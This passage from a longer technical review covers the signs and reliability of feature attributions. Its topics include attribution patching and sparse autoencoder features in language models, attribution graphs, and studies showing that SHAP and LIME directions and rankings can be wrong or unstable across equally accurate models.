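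The test concerns the median, so it can miss features that matter in only a minority of cases. Suppose a laboratory value affects the prediction only above a threshold that 10 percent of patients exceed, and the mean value is below that threshold. Masking the value then changes nothing for the other 90 percent, so the median is zero however much the value matters for the 10 percent.

In simulations with 12 relevant and seven irrelevant features, the method found all 12 relevant features in each of ten runs and flagged none of the irrelevant ones. It needs no retraining and took about a quarter as long as permutation importance. It was more than 1,000 times as fast as the next-fastest significance test in the comparison.

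Giesecke and colleagues then applied it to credit card defaults, with 23 variables. The six records of past repayment status had the highest scores, between 0.030 and 0.150. Marital status, sex and age were significant too, but their scores were at most 0.002. The table does not show whether the model assigns married borrowers a higher or a lower risk. The most recent payment amount has a score of −0.012, which means that masking the amount improves the predictions for most borrowers. A reader could easily misread the minus sign as showing that larger payments reduce the predicted risk.

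On a larger mortgage dataset, with about five million monthly records, 17 of 28 variables were significant. The current state of the loan scored 0.560, and the market mortgage rate came second with 0.006. Giesecke and colleagues explain the market rate's score by noting that borrowers refinance when market rates fall below their own. This is plausible, but the direction comes from economic reasoning, because the test would give the same score if the model had learned the opposite effect.

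The method could report a direction without extra model evaluations, because it already computes the prediction with and without the feature's actual value. For a numerical feature, the average slope between the actual and reference values is the difference between the two predictions divided by the difference between the two values. The same n·(p + 1) evaluations would therefore provide both a test of each feature's contribution to accuracy and a signed effect in the units of the prediction.

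## Signed effects of features inside neural networks

The features discussed so far have been a model's inputs, such as a patient's age or, in SPEX, the tokens of a text. A neural network also computes many quantities between its input and output, and researchers who study how a language model arrives at an answer treat these as features too. Even a small model can have hundreds of thousands of them. They have no names, and each can affect any of the thousands of tokens the model could produce next.

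A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers, called activations, at every token position. The last layer turns its vector into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers usually study a difference between logits. After "The teacher", for example, they might take the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". This metric, written m below, replaces the prediction f.

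### Features found by a sparse autoencoder

Single activations are hard to interpret because the same one often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

activation vector = a1·v1 + a2·v2 + … + constant + error

Each vj is the direction of one feature and stays fixed after training. The feature's activation, aj, measures how strongly the feature is present at that position. Most activations are zero, and the rest are normally positive.

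Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained 19 autoencoders to cover all six layers of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, for a total of about 620,000, of which some 1,860 are active at an average token position. The error term, the part of the activations that the features don't explain, accounts for 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations.

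A feature's activation has no natural unit like years or kilograms, so the effect of one more unit means little. Researchers instead compare the metric with and without the feature. Setting a feature to zero is known as ablation:

contribution of feature j = m(original) − m(with aj set to 0)

A positive contribution means that the feature raises the metric. Many papers, including the one by Marks and colleagues, subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the sign. Ablation is an experiment on the network, so it supports causal claims about the network's computation, but not about the world that the text describes.

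### Activation times gradient

A Taylor expansion estimates the result of an ablation without performing it. Let g be the slope of m in aj and h the second derivative, both at the original activations. Moving the feature by δ gives

m(aj + δ) = m(aj) + g·δ + ½·h·δ² + higher-order terms

Ablation is the move δ = −aj. Keeping only the slope term gives the activation-times-gradient score, which is in the units of the metric:

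contribution of feature j ≈ aj·g

Keeping the next term as well gives aj·g − ½·h·aj². As an example, suppose that three features each have an activation of 2 and that

m = −0.5·a1 + a2² + 3·min(a3, 1)

so that a3 makes no further difference once it exceeds 1.

| Feature | Slope | Activation times gradient | With the second-order term | Integrated gradients from zero | Exact contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
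| a1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| a2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| a3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The score is exact for a1, whose effect is linear, and twice the true contribution for a2, whose effect is curved. It is zero for a3, because the effect has saturated and the slope there is zero. Adding the second-order term doesn't help, since the curvature there is also zero. Integrated gradients, which averages the slope between zero and the current activation, recovers the full contribution.

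Activations are normally positive and the baseline is zero, so the score has the same sign as the slope. Shapley values are not guaranteed to have the same sign as the slope.

### One backward pass for all features

Attribution patching extends the score to replacement values other than zero. Researchers run the model on two texts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and estimate what would happen if one feature in the first text took its activation from the second:

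effect of patching feature j ≈ g·(aj in the second text − aj in the first text)

Activation patching, the exact version, makes the replacement and reruns the rest of the model. Like ablation, it needs one run for each feature. Removing each active feature of Pythia-70M once in a ten-token sentence would take about 18,600 runs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 1,024-token prompt involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

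Attribution patching needs two forward passes, one per text, and one backward pass. The backward pass starts at the metric m and works towards the first layer, using the chain rule to compute the slopes at each layer from those at the layer after it. This gives the slope of m with respect to every activation in the network. The slope with respect to a particular feature is the dot product of the activation slopes and the feature's direction vj, which takes little compute even for 100,000 features.

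However, one backward pass gives the features' effects on only one metric. Computing the effects of all features on every possible next token would take one backward pass per token in the vocabulary.

### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues attribute the most serious misses of attribution patching to two causes. One is saturation, as with a3 above. Language models move information between token positions through attention, which uses a softmax to distribute weight over the positions. If one position already has nearly all the weight, the slope is close to zero, even though a large change could move the weight elsewhere. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the attention weights exactly for each replacement and use slopes only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all the affected components together takes less computation than two forward passes.

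The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total of 0.1. If the approximation overstates the second effect by 20 percent, the total becomes 1.0 − 1.08 = −0.08, which has the wrong sign. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the resulting scores, which requires one backward pass per layer. But they average absolute values because they aim to find influential components, so the final score has no sign.

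### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, address curvature, the problem with a2. They write the error of attribution patching as

error = ½·δᵀHδ + remainder

where δ is the change in the component's activations and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. Software can obtain the product Hδ by differentiating g·δ, so it never has to compute the whole matrix. Most of the curvature comes from the layers after the component. When Zhang and Wang used only the curvature of the component's own activation function, the error exceeded 750 percent, which was worse than no correction.

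One correction can overshoot if the change is large. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the change into K steps and correct each one, which reduces the bound on the error in proportion to 1/K². They tested the method mainly on attention heads, the units that carry out attention. In the name task, the model has to complete a sentence like "Anna and Ben met, and Anna gave a book to" with the other name. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

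| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

A high ratio of the second-order term to the first-order score can indicate that the score is inaccurate. When the ratio is close to 1, the correction is large enough to change the score's sign. One head in GPT-2 had a true effect of 0.765 but a score of 0.174. Its ratio was 1.32, and the correction raised the estimate to 0.404. In Pythia-410M, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89 percent of those with errors above 50 percent, but 64 percent of the flagged components were false alarms.

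The correction loses the main advantage of attribution patching, because it takes a forward pass and two backward passes for each component. Patching a component exactly takes one forward pass, so for a component that needs checking, exact patching uses less compute and is more accurate.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use additional exact runs to correct attribution patching scores. They measure 256 neurons per layer exactly, including a random sample from across the range of scores, and shift all the remaining scores by the sample's median error. The shift helps because the errors within one prompt tend to have the same sign. On Gemma-2-9B, this method lowered the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same time for exact runs on the highest-scoring neurons. The shift can also determine the sign of scores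 near zero.

Corrections learned from earlier prompts were less dependable. They reduced the error of average effects by 75 to 79 percent on factual questions but increased it by 52 percent on the name task in one model. The paper leaves autoencoder features to future work.

### Scores compared with real interventions

First-order scores seem to work well for autoencoder features. Zhang and Wang compared them with exact patching for about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 and found correlations of at least 0.9996. But a few large effects can dominate such a correlation, so a high value is weak evidence that small effects have the right sign. Marks and colleagues also found good agreement in Pythia-70M, except in the earliest layers, where attribution patching underestimated some effects. They switched to integrated gradients with ten steps, which was more accurate. The computation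 this method needs grows with the number of steps and the depth of the network, because features that depend on one another need separate passes.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared the predicted signs of feature effects with the results of ablations. They used four pairs of a language model and an autoencoder, with tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. Among ablations that changed the output, activation times gradient predicted the right sign in 91 to 97 percent of cases. A linear probe, which regresses the output on a feature's activation across prompts, did so in only 17 to 35 percent. Part of the gap arises because the probe used only the last token position, so it predicted no change for features that were active only earlier in the text. Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong signs.

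The probe also fails for a more general reason. Natural prompts provide evidence about how the output varies only along combinations of activations that occur together. Changing one feature alone usually moves the network in a direction the prompts don't cover, and the data fit any slope in that direction. The same problem makes coefficients ambiguous in a regression with more features than observations. A gradient avoids it because it is calculated from the network's own computation.

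Guo and colleagues also steered the models by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations. For small steps, the scores matched the measured effects almost exactly. When the step was as large as the feature's highest observed activation, nearly all the scores still had the right sign. At five times that size, the effect per unit differed from the score by more than half for most features, so scores computed from the original activations do not reliably predict the effects of strong steering.

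Among candidates from an earlier selection, the gradient score gave the top rank to the feature with the strongest response to steering in 16 of 28 comparisons, and the probe coefficient did so in one. The steering steps were equal to the highest observed activation.

### Joining effects into paths

An attribution graph shows how features act on one another. Each arrow has a signed weight that estimates how much an earlier feature changes a later one. To first order, this weight is the earlier feature's activation times the slope of the later feature with respect to it. A path's contribution is the first feature's activation times the product of the slopes along the path. Suppose feature A has an activation of 3, B rises by 0.5 per unit of A, and the metric falls by 2 per unit of B. The path through B then contributes 3·0.5·(−2) = −3. If a second path, through C, contributes 4.5, the total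 effect of A is +1.5, even though the path through B lowers the metric.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) constructs such graphs for an 18-layer language model after replacing some of its parts with more interpretable ones trained to imitate them. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effect of every active feature on the other features and the logits. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as a partial account of the steps that lead to an output.

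A single token position with 1,860 active features has more than a million pairs of them, so researchers remove weak features and arrows. Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of Pythia-70M's ability to match verbs to their subjects, on average over four sentence types. For one of these types, they chose a graph small enough to label by hand. It had 86 nodes and accounted for 21 percent of the model's performance.

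#### When the active features change

An arrow in an attribution graph can be wrong because an intervention changes which features are active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied TopK autoencoders, which compute a score for every feature and keep only the k highest. Suppose k is 2 and the three highest scores are 5, 3 and 2.9. An ablation in the previous layer lowers the second score to 2.8, so the third feature replaces the second. The second feature's activation drops from 3 to 0, and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9. The attribution graph assumes that the same features remain active, so it predicts a fall of 0.2 for the second feature and no change for the third.

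In five public pairs of autoencoders for neighbouring layers of Pythia models, removing one feature changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. When it did, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73 to 84 percent of the squared change in activations, on average. In an autoencoder with a ReLU rule, where features enter with activations near zero, such features accounted for only 5 percent.

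Li's remedy, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then selects the top k again. For one pair of autoencoders, this reduced the median error from 74 to 12 percent of the true change. However, the original graph's activations, though less accurate for individual features, better predicted the effect on the model's choice of verb. The features that enter and leave the top k imply a larger change in the underlying activation vector than the model makes.

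Graphs also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Li transferred graphs between autoencoders trained from different random starting points. The graphs lost much of their content when each autoencoder kept only its own active features, and the lost content belonged to features just below the cutoff.

### Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis

Scores and graphs describe particular texts. A general statement such as "this feature raises the logit of France" holds only if the feature has similar effects across texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) introduces Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to test whether a feature's effects are similar in this way. The paper applies the method to the language model Gemma-2-2B and three autoencoders for its activations after layer 12, each with 65,536 features. The autoencoders differ in the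 rule that decides which features are active: ReLU, TopK, or a variant called Matryoshka Batch TopK.

For each feature, the analysis has four steps:

1. Take a text in which the feature is active, and replace the activations at the chosen token position with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them.
2. Make a second reconstruction with the feature set to zero.
3. Run the remaining layers on both versions and subtract the first set of logits from the second. The result is a vector with one number per token in the vocabulary.
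4. Repeat this for up to 64 contexts, scale every vector to length 1 and compare their directions.

Because both runs use the reconstruction, the autoencoder's error term does not enter the comparison.

The method first computes the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors, which is 1 if they all point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. If the average is too low, the method checks whether the vectors point in opposite directions along one line, fall into a few clusters, or fit into a space of at most eight dimensions. It does not classify features with fewer than eight usable contexts.

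#### Results for facts and for operations on the prompt

Hoang and colleagues first examined features involved in facts about cities. An existing method had searched for a small set of features whose replacement changes the country that the model names for a city, but not the city's language or continent. It selected 19,382 features across the three autoencoders, and 10,632 of them had enough contexts:

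| Effects of removing the feature | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka Batch TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with enough contexts | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| One direction | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| One line, with both signs | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Several directions | 13.9% | 37.0% | 30.2% |
| No clear pattern | 85.8% | 61.8% | 69.4% |

Only 25 of the 10,632 features had effects in a single consistent direction. The row for several directions includes 607 features whose effects vary within a few dimensions around an average direction. For these 607 features, an average effect may still be informative if the report also gives its spread.

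The second group contains features for operations on the prompt. They were active in at least 90 percent of the examples of a task whose answer depends on the text itself, such as copying a word that followed an earlier pattern or translating a word in a given format. Four tasks and three autoencoders yielded 239 selections, with some features counted for more than one task. Three had effects in one direction, three had effects in several directions, and 233 showed no clear pattern.

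Yet these features clearly affect the model's accuracy. In a reasoning task with invented words, removing 20 of them together reduced accuracy from 100 to 17.9 percent, the largest drop among the 12 combinations of task and autoencoder. Removing 20 other features with similar activity left accuracy at 92.1 percent on average. The smallest drop, for copying with the ReLU autoencoder, was 4.3 percentage points. Hoang and colleagues removed each set as a whole, so the test doesn't show that every feature in a set is necessary.

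#### Causal effects without a fixed direction

Removing a feature always shifts the activations of its own layer along the same direction, vj. Later layers process this shift together with the rest of the context, so the effect on the logits can differ between contexts.

Take a vocabulary of three words and a feature that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the text. Suppose that removing the feature lowers the logit of the word to be copied by 2:

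| Word to be copied | Change in "apple" | Change in "car" | Change in "tree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| tree | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Average | −2/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 |

The feature matters in every context, but the cosine similarity between any two rows is zero. Averaging the rows doesn't show the effect either, because the average changes all logits equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The same problem occurs with x3 in the running example.

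The feature nevertheless changes the correct word's logit by −2 every time. Hoang and colleagues compare whole logit vectors, so their results do not rule out effects of consistent sign and size on a well-chosen metric. The results do show that adding a fixed direction to the logits would rarely reproduce a feature's effect.

The results come from one layer of one model. "No clear pattern" means that a feature passed none of the tests at the chosen thresholds. More contexts or different thresholds could still reveal a pattern.

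### Computing, confirming and reading the scores

First-order scores still take little compute as the number of features grows, but exact confirmation takes a run for each feature in each context. Testing the 10,632 classified features in 64 contexts each would take about 680,000 ablation runs, all for one layer and one type of fact. Li's margin graph does not save time, since exact recomputation was faster at every number of interventions that Li timed.

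Kramár and colleagues recommend computing first-order scores for every component, then patching components one at a time to measure their exact effects, starting with the largest absolute scores. This removes false positives among the top components. To look for missed effects, they patch random subsets of the remaining components together, which gives a statistical bound on how large any missed effect could be. For components that haven't been patched individually, the estimated sign of a small effect can still be wrong.

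Adding up a feature's scores across positions can also hide effects, because scores with opposite signs cancel. Gu, Beattie and colleagues encountered this problem in image models, where the positions are image patches (*From Activation to Intervention*, 2026). They add up absolute values to choose the features and use signed slopes to decide which way to move each one.

Someone also has to work out what the features represent. Marks and colleagues tested this on a classifier trained to predict professions from biographies in which gender and profession coincided perfectly. A person inspected the features with large effects and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the profession. Without retraining, the accuracy for profession on balanced data rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent. The scores had narrowed the features to a list that one person could read, but a person still had to judge each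 one.

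## How often reported directions and rankings are correct

Suppose an explanation of a sales model gives price a positive effect. To test this against the model, an analyst can raise the price, run the model again and check whether predicted sales rise. Even if they do, real customers may buy less at higher prices. The model may have learned from data in which shops raised prices in busy seasons. Testing whether higher prices make customers buy more requires knowing how the data were generated, which researchers usually know only in experiments and simulations.

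Many published studies make claims about the data after checking, at most, how features affect the model's predictions. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME. Of these, 75.4 percent drew conclusions about the direction of features' effects and 97.8 percent about their strength. In 42.5 percent of all the studies, and 16.1 percent of those in leading journals, the researchers treated the explanations as evidence about the data. For example, they wrote that a feature makes customers more likely to leave when they had shown only that the model predicts it.

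### A simulation with known directions

To find out how often such conclusions would be right, Wang and colleagues generated 81 datasets from known formulas, one for each combination of these settings:

| Property | Values |
|---|---|
| Number of features | 10, 20, 30 |
| Correlation between one pair of features | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Number of squared terms | 0, 5, 10 |
| Number of interaction terms (products of two features) | 0, 5, 10 |

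Each dataset had 5,000 observations, a yes-or-no outcome, little noise and random coefficients between −1 and 1. The researchers trained several types of model on each dataset and explained the most accurate one.

Their measure of direction compares the explanation with the true formula when one feature moves by a step δ and the others stay fixed:

direction alignment of xj = share of observations and steps for which the explanation and the true outcome change in the same direction

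For SHAP, the change in the explanation is the feature's Shapley value after the step minus its value before. Using this change avoids the problem that the sign of a single Shapley value depends on the baseline. For LIME, the change is the coefficient times δ. If the true change is negligible, the explanation passes when its own change is small too. Guessing the direction would score about 0.5.

Strength alignment is the Spearman correlation between two rankings of the p features:

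strength alignment = 1 − 6·Σ (rank from the trained model − rank from the true formula)² / (p·(p² − 1))

The same explainer produces both rankings, so for SHAP the true ranking orders features by mean absolute Shapley values computed from the true formula. The score therefore tests whether the model learned the formula, but not whether mean absolute Shapley values are a good measure of feature strength. With 10 features, swapping the first and the seventh lowers the score from 1 to 0.56.

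On average, both explainers did well, and SHAP did better than LIME. LIME's mean direction alignment was at least 0.9 for all but the largest steps. But the results varied widely between datasets. In the worst cases, LIME's direction alignment and SHAP's strength alignment both fell to about 0.5, which for direction is no better than guessing. SHAP's direction alignment fell less in its worst cases. The direction scores cover only the five features with the largest explanation values in each dataset, so they provide little evidence about weak effects, whose signs are harder to get right.

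A model can match the true formula exactly and still get a low score. In the earlier example f = 2·x3 − 3·x1·x3, the Shapley value of x3 always rises with x3, but the outcome falls as x3 rises for a third of the observations, so the direction alignment of x3 is 2/3. Some of the misalignment in the simulation may therefore come from the explainer rather than the model.

### Why accurate models can have wrong signs

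Correlation between features was the main property of the data that lowered alignment. Squared terms and interactions lowered it less. For example, in the datasets with a correlation of 1, x2 is an exact copy of x1, so the data determine only the sum of their coefficients, as in the earlier case of identical columns. If the true coefficients are 0.8 and −0.3, a model that gives each feature a weight of 0.25 predicts equally well but has the wrong sign for x2. If x2 is among the five features in the score and the other four have the right sign, direction alignment is 0.8.

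Increasing the number of features by itself raised alignment by less than 1 percent, which Wang and colleagues regard as negligible. However, no dataset had more than one correlated pair of features, whether it had 10 features or 30. Real datasets often gain correlated features as they grow, for instance when a hospital adds more blood tests. The simulation shows that adding unrelated features did little harm within this range, but not that signs remain reliable with thousands of features.

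Wang and colleagues also trained models with accuracies between 70 and 90 percent on each dataset. A 5-percentage-point increase in accuracy was associated with a 0.104 increase in SHAP's direction alignment. They conclude that high accuracy is necessary, because a model that predicts poorly has not learned the process that generated the data. This holds for their simulation, where the outcome was almost fully predictable, but in noisy data a model can have the right signs despite low accuracy. For example, if the outcome is x1 plus noise with nine times the variance of x1, even the true formula explains only 10 percent of the outcome's variance.

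High accuracy does not guarantee correct directions and rankings, because many models can be equally accurate but use the features differently. This is called the Rashomon effect. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues compared ten models with test accuracies within 3 percentage points of each other. In one dataset with 20 features, a feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. On average, a feature's rank varied by about a tenth of the number of features, which is two places when there are 20 features.

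Retraining the same type of model can also change the ranking. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. They also proved that a ranking of correlated features cannot at once be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete (ordering every pair). If two good models rank a pair in opposite orders, a ranking that is the same for both and has no ties must contradict one of them. This result is about differences between models, unlike the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns a single model.

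Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 real datasets, using only observations for which all five predicted the same class. In 35.4 percent of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' Shapley values was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression. On datasets with more than 50 features, the average between a tree model and the logistic regression fell to 0.29. Unlike in the simulation, agreement was lower with more features, although the datasets with more features may also have had more correlations and interactions.

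Some of the gap between model types may come from how the SHAP values were calculated, because Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP with 1,000 samples for the logistic regression. In a further experiment, XGBoost models with different random seeds agreed perfectly, but XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed would have had no effect. This result therefore does not seem to contradict the instability that Caraker and colleagues found.

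### Agreement between models as a warning sign

An analyst who doesn't know the true formula can still train several accurate models and compare their explanations. Wang and colleagues tested whether this agreement predicts alignment with the truth. They measured agreement in two ways: the rank correlation between two models' feature rankings, and the share of observations for which the models predict the same class. The table gives the correlation of each with alignment across their datasets:

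| Models agree on | SHAP direction | SHAP strength | LIME direction | LIME strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature rankings | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Predictions | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

When models agree on a ranking, that is a good sign that the ranking is right but only a weak sign that the directions are. The correlation between ranking agreement and direction alignment is 0.33, which accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation in direction alignment. One likely reason is that the rankings use absolute values, so two models can rank features identically while giving them opposite signs. Comparing signs across models would be a more direct check, but the study doesn't test this.

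Models with the same top feature sometimes respond to it in opposite directions. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) compared accurate models of California house prices and of wine quality in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. When two models had the same top feature for an observation, the researchers raised that feature's value and checked whether both predictions moved the same way. They moved in opposite directions in 1 to 2 percent of cases for house prices and in 14 percent for wine.

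Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score for single predictions, calculated by averaging the rank correlations between every pair of models' Shapley values. The study computed the score from four models and compared their explanations with those of a fifth. The fifth model agreed in 89 percent of cases with a score above 0.7, and in 34 percent of cases with a score below 0.5. A high score therefore suggests that another model would give a similar explanation, but that explanation may still be wrong. For example, every model trained on the sales data from the beginning of this section could agree that higher prices increase sales.

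The bootstrap stability score in *φ-Table* cannot replace such comparisons, because it comes from resampling observations while keeping the same model. For linear models, methods that control the directional false discovery rate limit the share of wrong signs, under stated assumptions. None of the studies here offers a comparable guarantee for SHAP or LIME.

### Averaging models or their explanations

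If several models are equally good, an analyst can average their predictions and explain the combined model (an ensemble), or explain each model and average the explanations. For signed effects, the two methods often give the same answer. Shapley values are linear in the model, so the average of the models' Shapley values equals the Shapley value of the average model, as long as the background data and output scale are the same. The same is true of forward marginal effects.

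The order of averaging across models and measuring feature effects matters when the measure uses absolute values or squared errors. Suppose x2 is a copy of x1, and two models are 3·x1 − x2 and −x1 + 3·x2. Both predict 2·x1 on the data. The average model is x1 + x2, with coefficients of 1 and 1, but the two models' absolute coefficients average 2 and 2. Averaging can also give a stable but wrong answer. If 3·x1 − x2 is the true process, the average model gives x2 a positive sign when its true effect is negative.

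Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, studied importance scores based on prediction error. These included leave-one-covariate-out importance and SAGE, which uses Shapley's formula to divide a model's predictive performance among the features. Averaging such scores over models keeps the bias caused by each model's own prediction errors. In an ensemble, some of these errors cancel before the score is calculated. For leave-one-covariate-out importance with squared error, they derive

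error of the ensemble's score ≈ error of the averaged scores · [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/B ]

where B is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their predictions. The formula leaves out errors due to the limited test data and applies when the models' excess error comes mainly from random variation between them. With 10 models and ρ = 0.5, explaining the ensemble reduces the error by 45 percent.

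In tests on three known formulas with 20 features, explaining the ensemble gave more accurate scores and better separated relevant from irrelevant features. The theory predicts a smaller advantage for permutation importance, because the same model's error appears in both terms of the difference and cancels.

Paillard and colleagues also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 people. An ensemble of 10 boosted tree models explained 62 percent of the variance, compared with 54 percent for the average single model. Two insulin-related proteins, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, had clear importance in the ensemble, but the error bars on their average importance across single models largely overlapped with zero. Earlier biological research links both proteins to lower fat mass, a direction that the importance scores could not have shown.

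Caraker and colleagues instead average mean absolute Shapley values over separately trained models. They report that with at least 25 models, fewer than 1 percent of rankings flip. The number needed for a particular pair of features is

M = 2.71·σ²/Δ²

where Δ is the average gap between the two features' scores and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models. For a gap of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05, 17 models are enough to keep the probability of a reversed order at about 5 percent. If the gap is zero, no number of models is enough, and the method reports a tie.

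The evidence on whether averaging improves directions is unclear. Wang and colleagues averaged explanations over ten accurate models for each dataset. They state in the main text that this improved SHAP's direction alignment, but in the appendix they report a significant decrease. According to both, averaging didn't remove the worst failures.

### When methods disagree about the same model

Even with a single model, different methods can give different signs and rankings. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often encountered such disagreements. Nineteen considered a mismatch in direction to be a disagreement, but almost none expected the numerical values to match. Krishna and colleagues therefore compared the k features with the largest absolute values from each method:

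sign agreement = features in both lists with the same sign / k

rank agreement = features in the same position in both lists / k

A feature that appears in only one list lowers both scores. With k = 5, a sign agreement of 0.6 can mean that the lists share three features and all three signs match.

The running example shows that attributions can disagree even when each is calculated exactly. For the observation (1, 1, −1) explained earlier, LIME and SHAP have a sign agreement of 2/3 with k = 3, because they give x3 opposite signs. SHAP and integrated gradients from zero have a sign agreement of 1 but a rank agreement of 1/3, because SHAP ranks x1 first and integrated gradients ranks x2 first.

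Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on tabular, text and image data. For a neural network trained on criminal risk scores with seven features, plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over nearby points. Integrated gradients agreed well with the gradient multiplied by the input. Agreement between these two groups was generally poor, which is expected because the first group measures slopes and the second measures contributions.

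The methods disagreed more on credit data with 20 features, and more still on news texts, where rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Longer lists can be ordered in more ways, so some of this decline would occur even if the methods were equally reliable. On images divided into regions, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a sign agreement of 0.92. In 86 percent of responses to a separate user study, participants either used an arbitrary rule to choose between conflicting explanations, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

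#### Errors and differences in definition

Changing the baseline can reverse the signs of feature attributions without any error. Sarpong and Commey cite a case in which integrated gradients gave opposite signs for most features when computed from a zero baseline and from a mean baseline. They regard this as a failure only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the only correct one. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) notes that a relevant feature can become irrelevant under another baseline.

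If two calculations use the same model, value function, baseline and output scale, they should give the same Shapley values, and any difference is an estimation error. Repeating the calculation with new random samples shows the size of this error. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates this error from the variation caused by retraining. Retraining generally caused more of the disagreement on small datasets, while the explainer caused more on large ones. Sampling error therefore still needs to be checked when there is a lot of training data.

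Some methods hardly depend on the model, so their explanations are wrong under any definition of a feature's effect. In a well-known test for this, researchers replace a neural network's trained weights with random numbers and recompute the explanation. A method fails if its explanation changes too little. Sarpong and Commey list guided backpropagation, a method for highlighting pixels, among those that fail.

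A good surrogate fit does not rule out problems with the attributions. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that replacing numerical features with ranges, such as age groups, changed LIME's attributions but left the fit of its linear surrogate almost unchanged.

Benchmarks with known answers also have to define "correct". *XAI-Units* (2025) provides models whose attributions relative to a baseline are known, so a method that correctly reports slopes can score badly. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) argues that local explanations should not be judged against a global ranking, because contributions can vary between observations. It calculates the correct answer for each observation by changing the features of a known function.

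Spieker and colleagues check explanations against the model's own predictions, so they don't need a known answer. In 26 percent of cases for wine quality, moving the feature with the largest Shapley value changed the prediction less than moving the one with the smallest. The figure was 20 percent for LIME on the same task, and 6 percent for house prices with both methods. The sizes were less reliable than the order. In 33 to 70 percent of cases, the ratio between the effects of moving the top two features did not match the ratio of their attributions.

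Such a mismatch need not be an error for Shapley values. For example, if f = x1 + 2·x2 and both features average zero, the Shapley values at x1 = 3 and x2 = 0.5 are exactly 3 and 1, but raising x1 by one unit raises the prediction by exactly 1, and raising x2 by one unit raises it by exactly 2.

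## Keeping many signed effects readable

A model with 200 features has 200 signed effects, or 200 curves if the effects are not linear. Someone has to read them, remember them and use them for tasks such as checking the model or explaining a decision. In experiments that vary how much information people get, more information often doesn't help and sometimes makes their judgments worse.

### Two features or eight

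In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four online experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated apartment prices in a New York neighbourhood using a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or didn't. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight feature values and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences between the groups came from how the model was presented.

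In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. A fifth of them worked without a model. People who saw two coefficients guessed the model's predictions best, and people who saw eight did worst, behind those who saw none.
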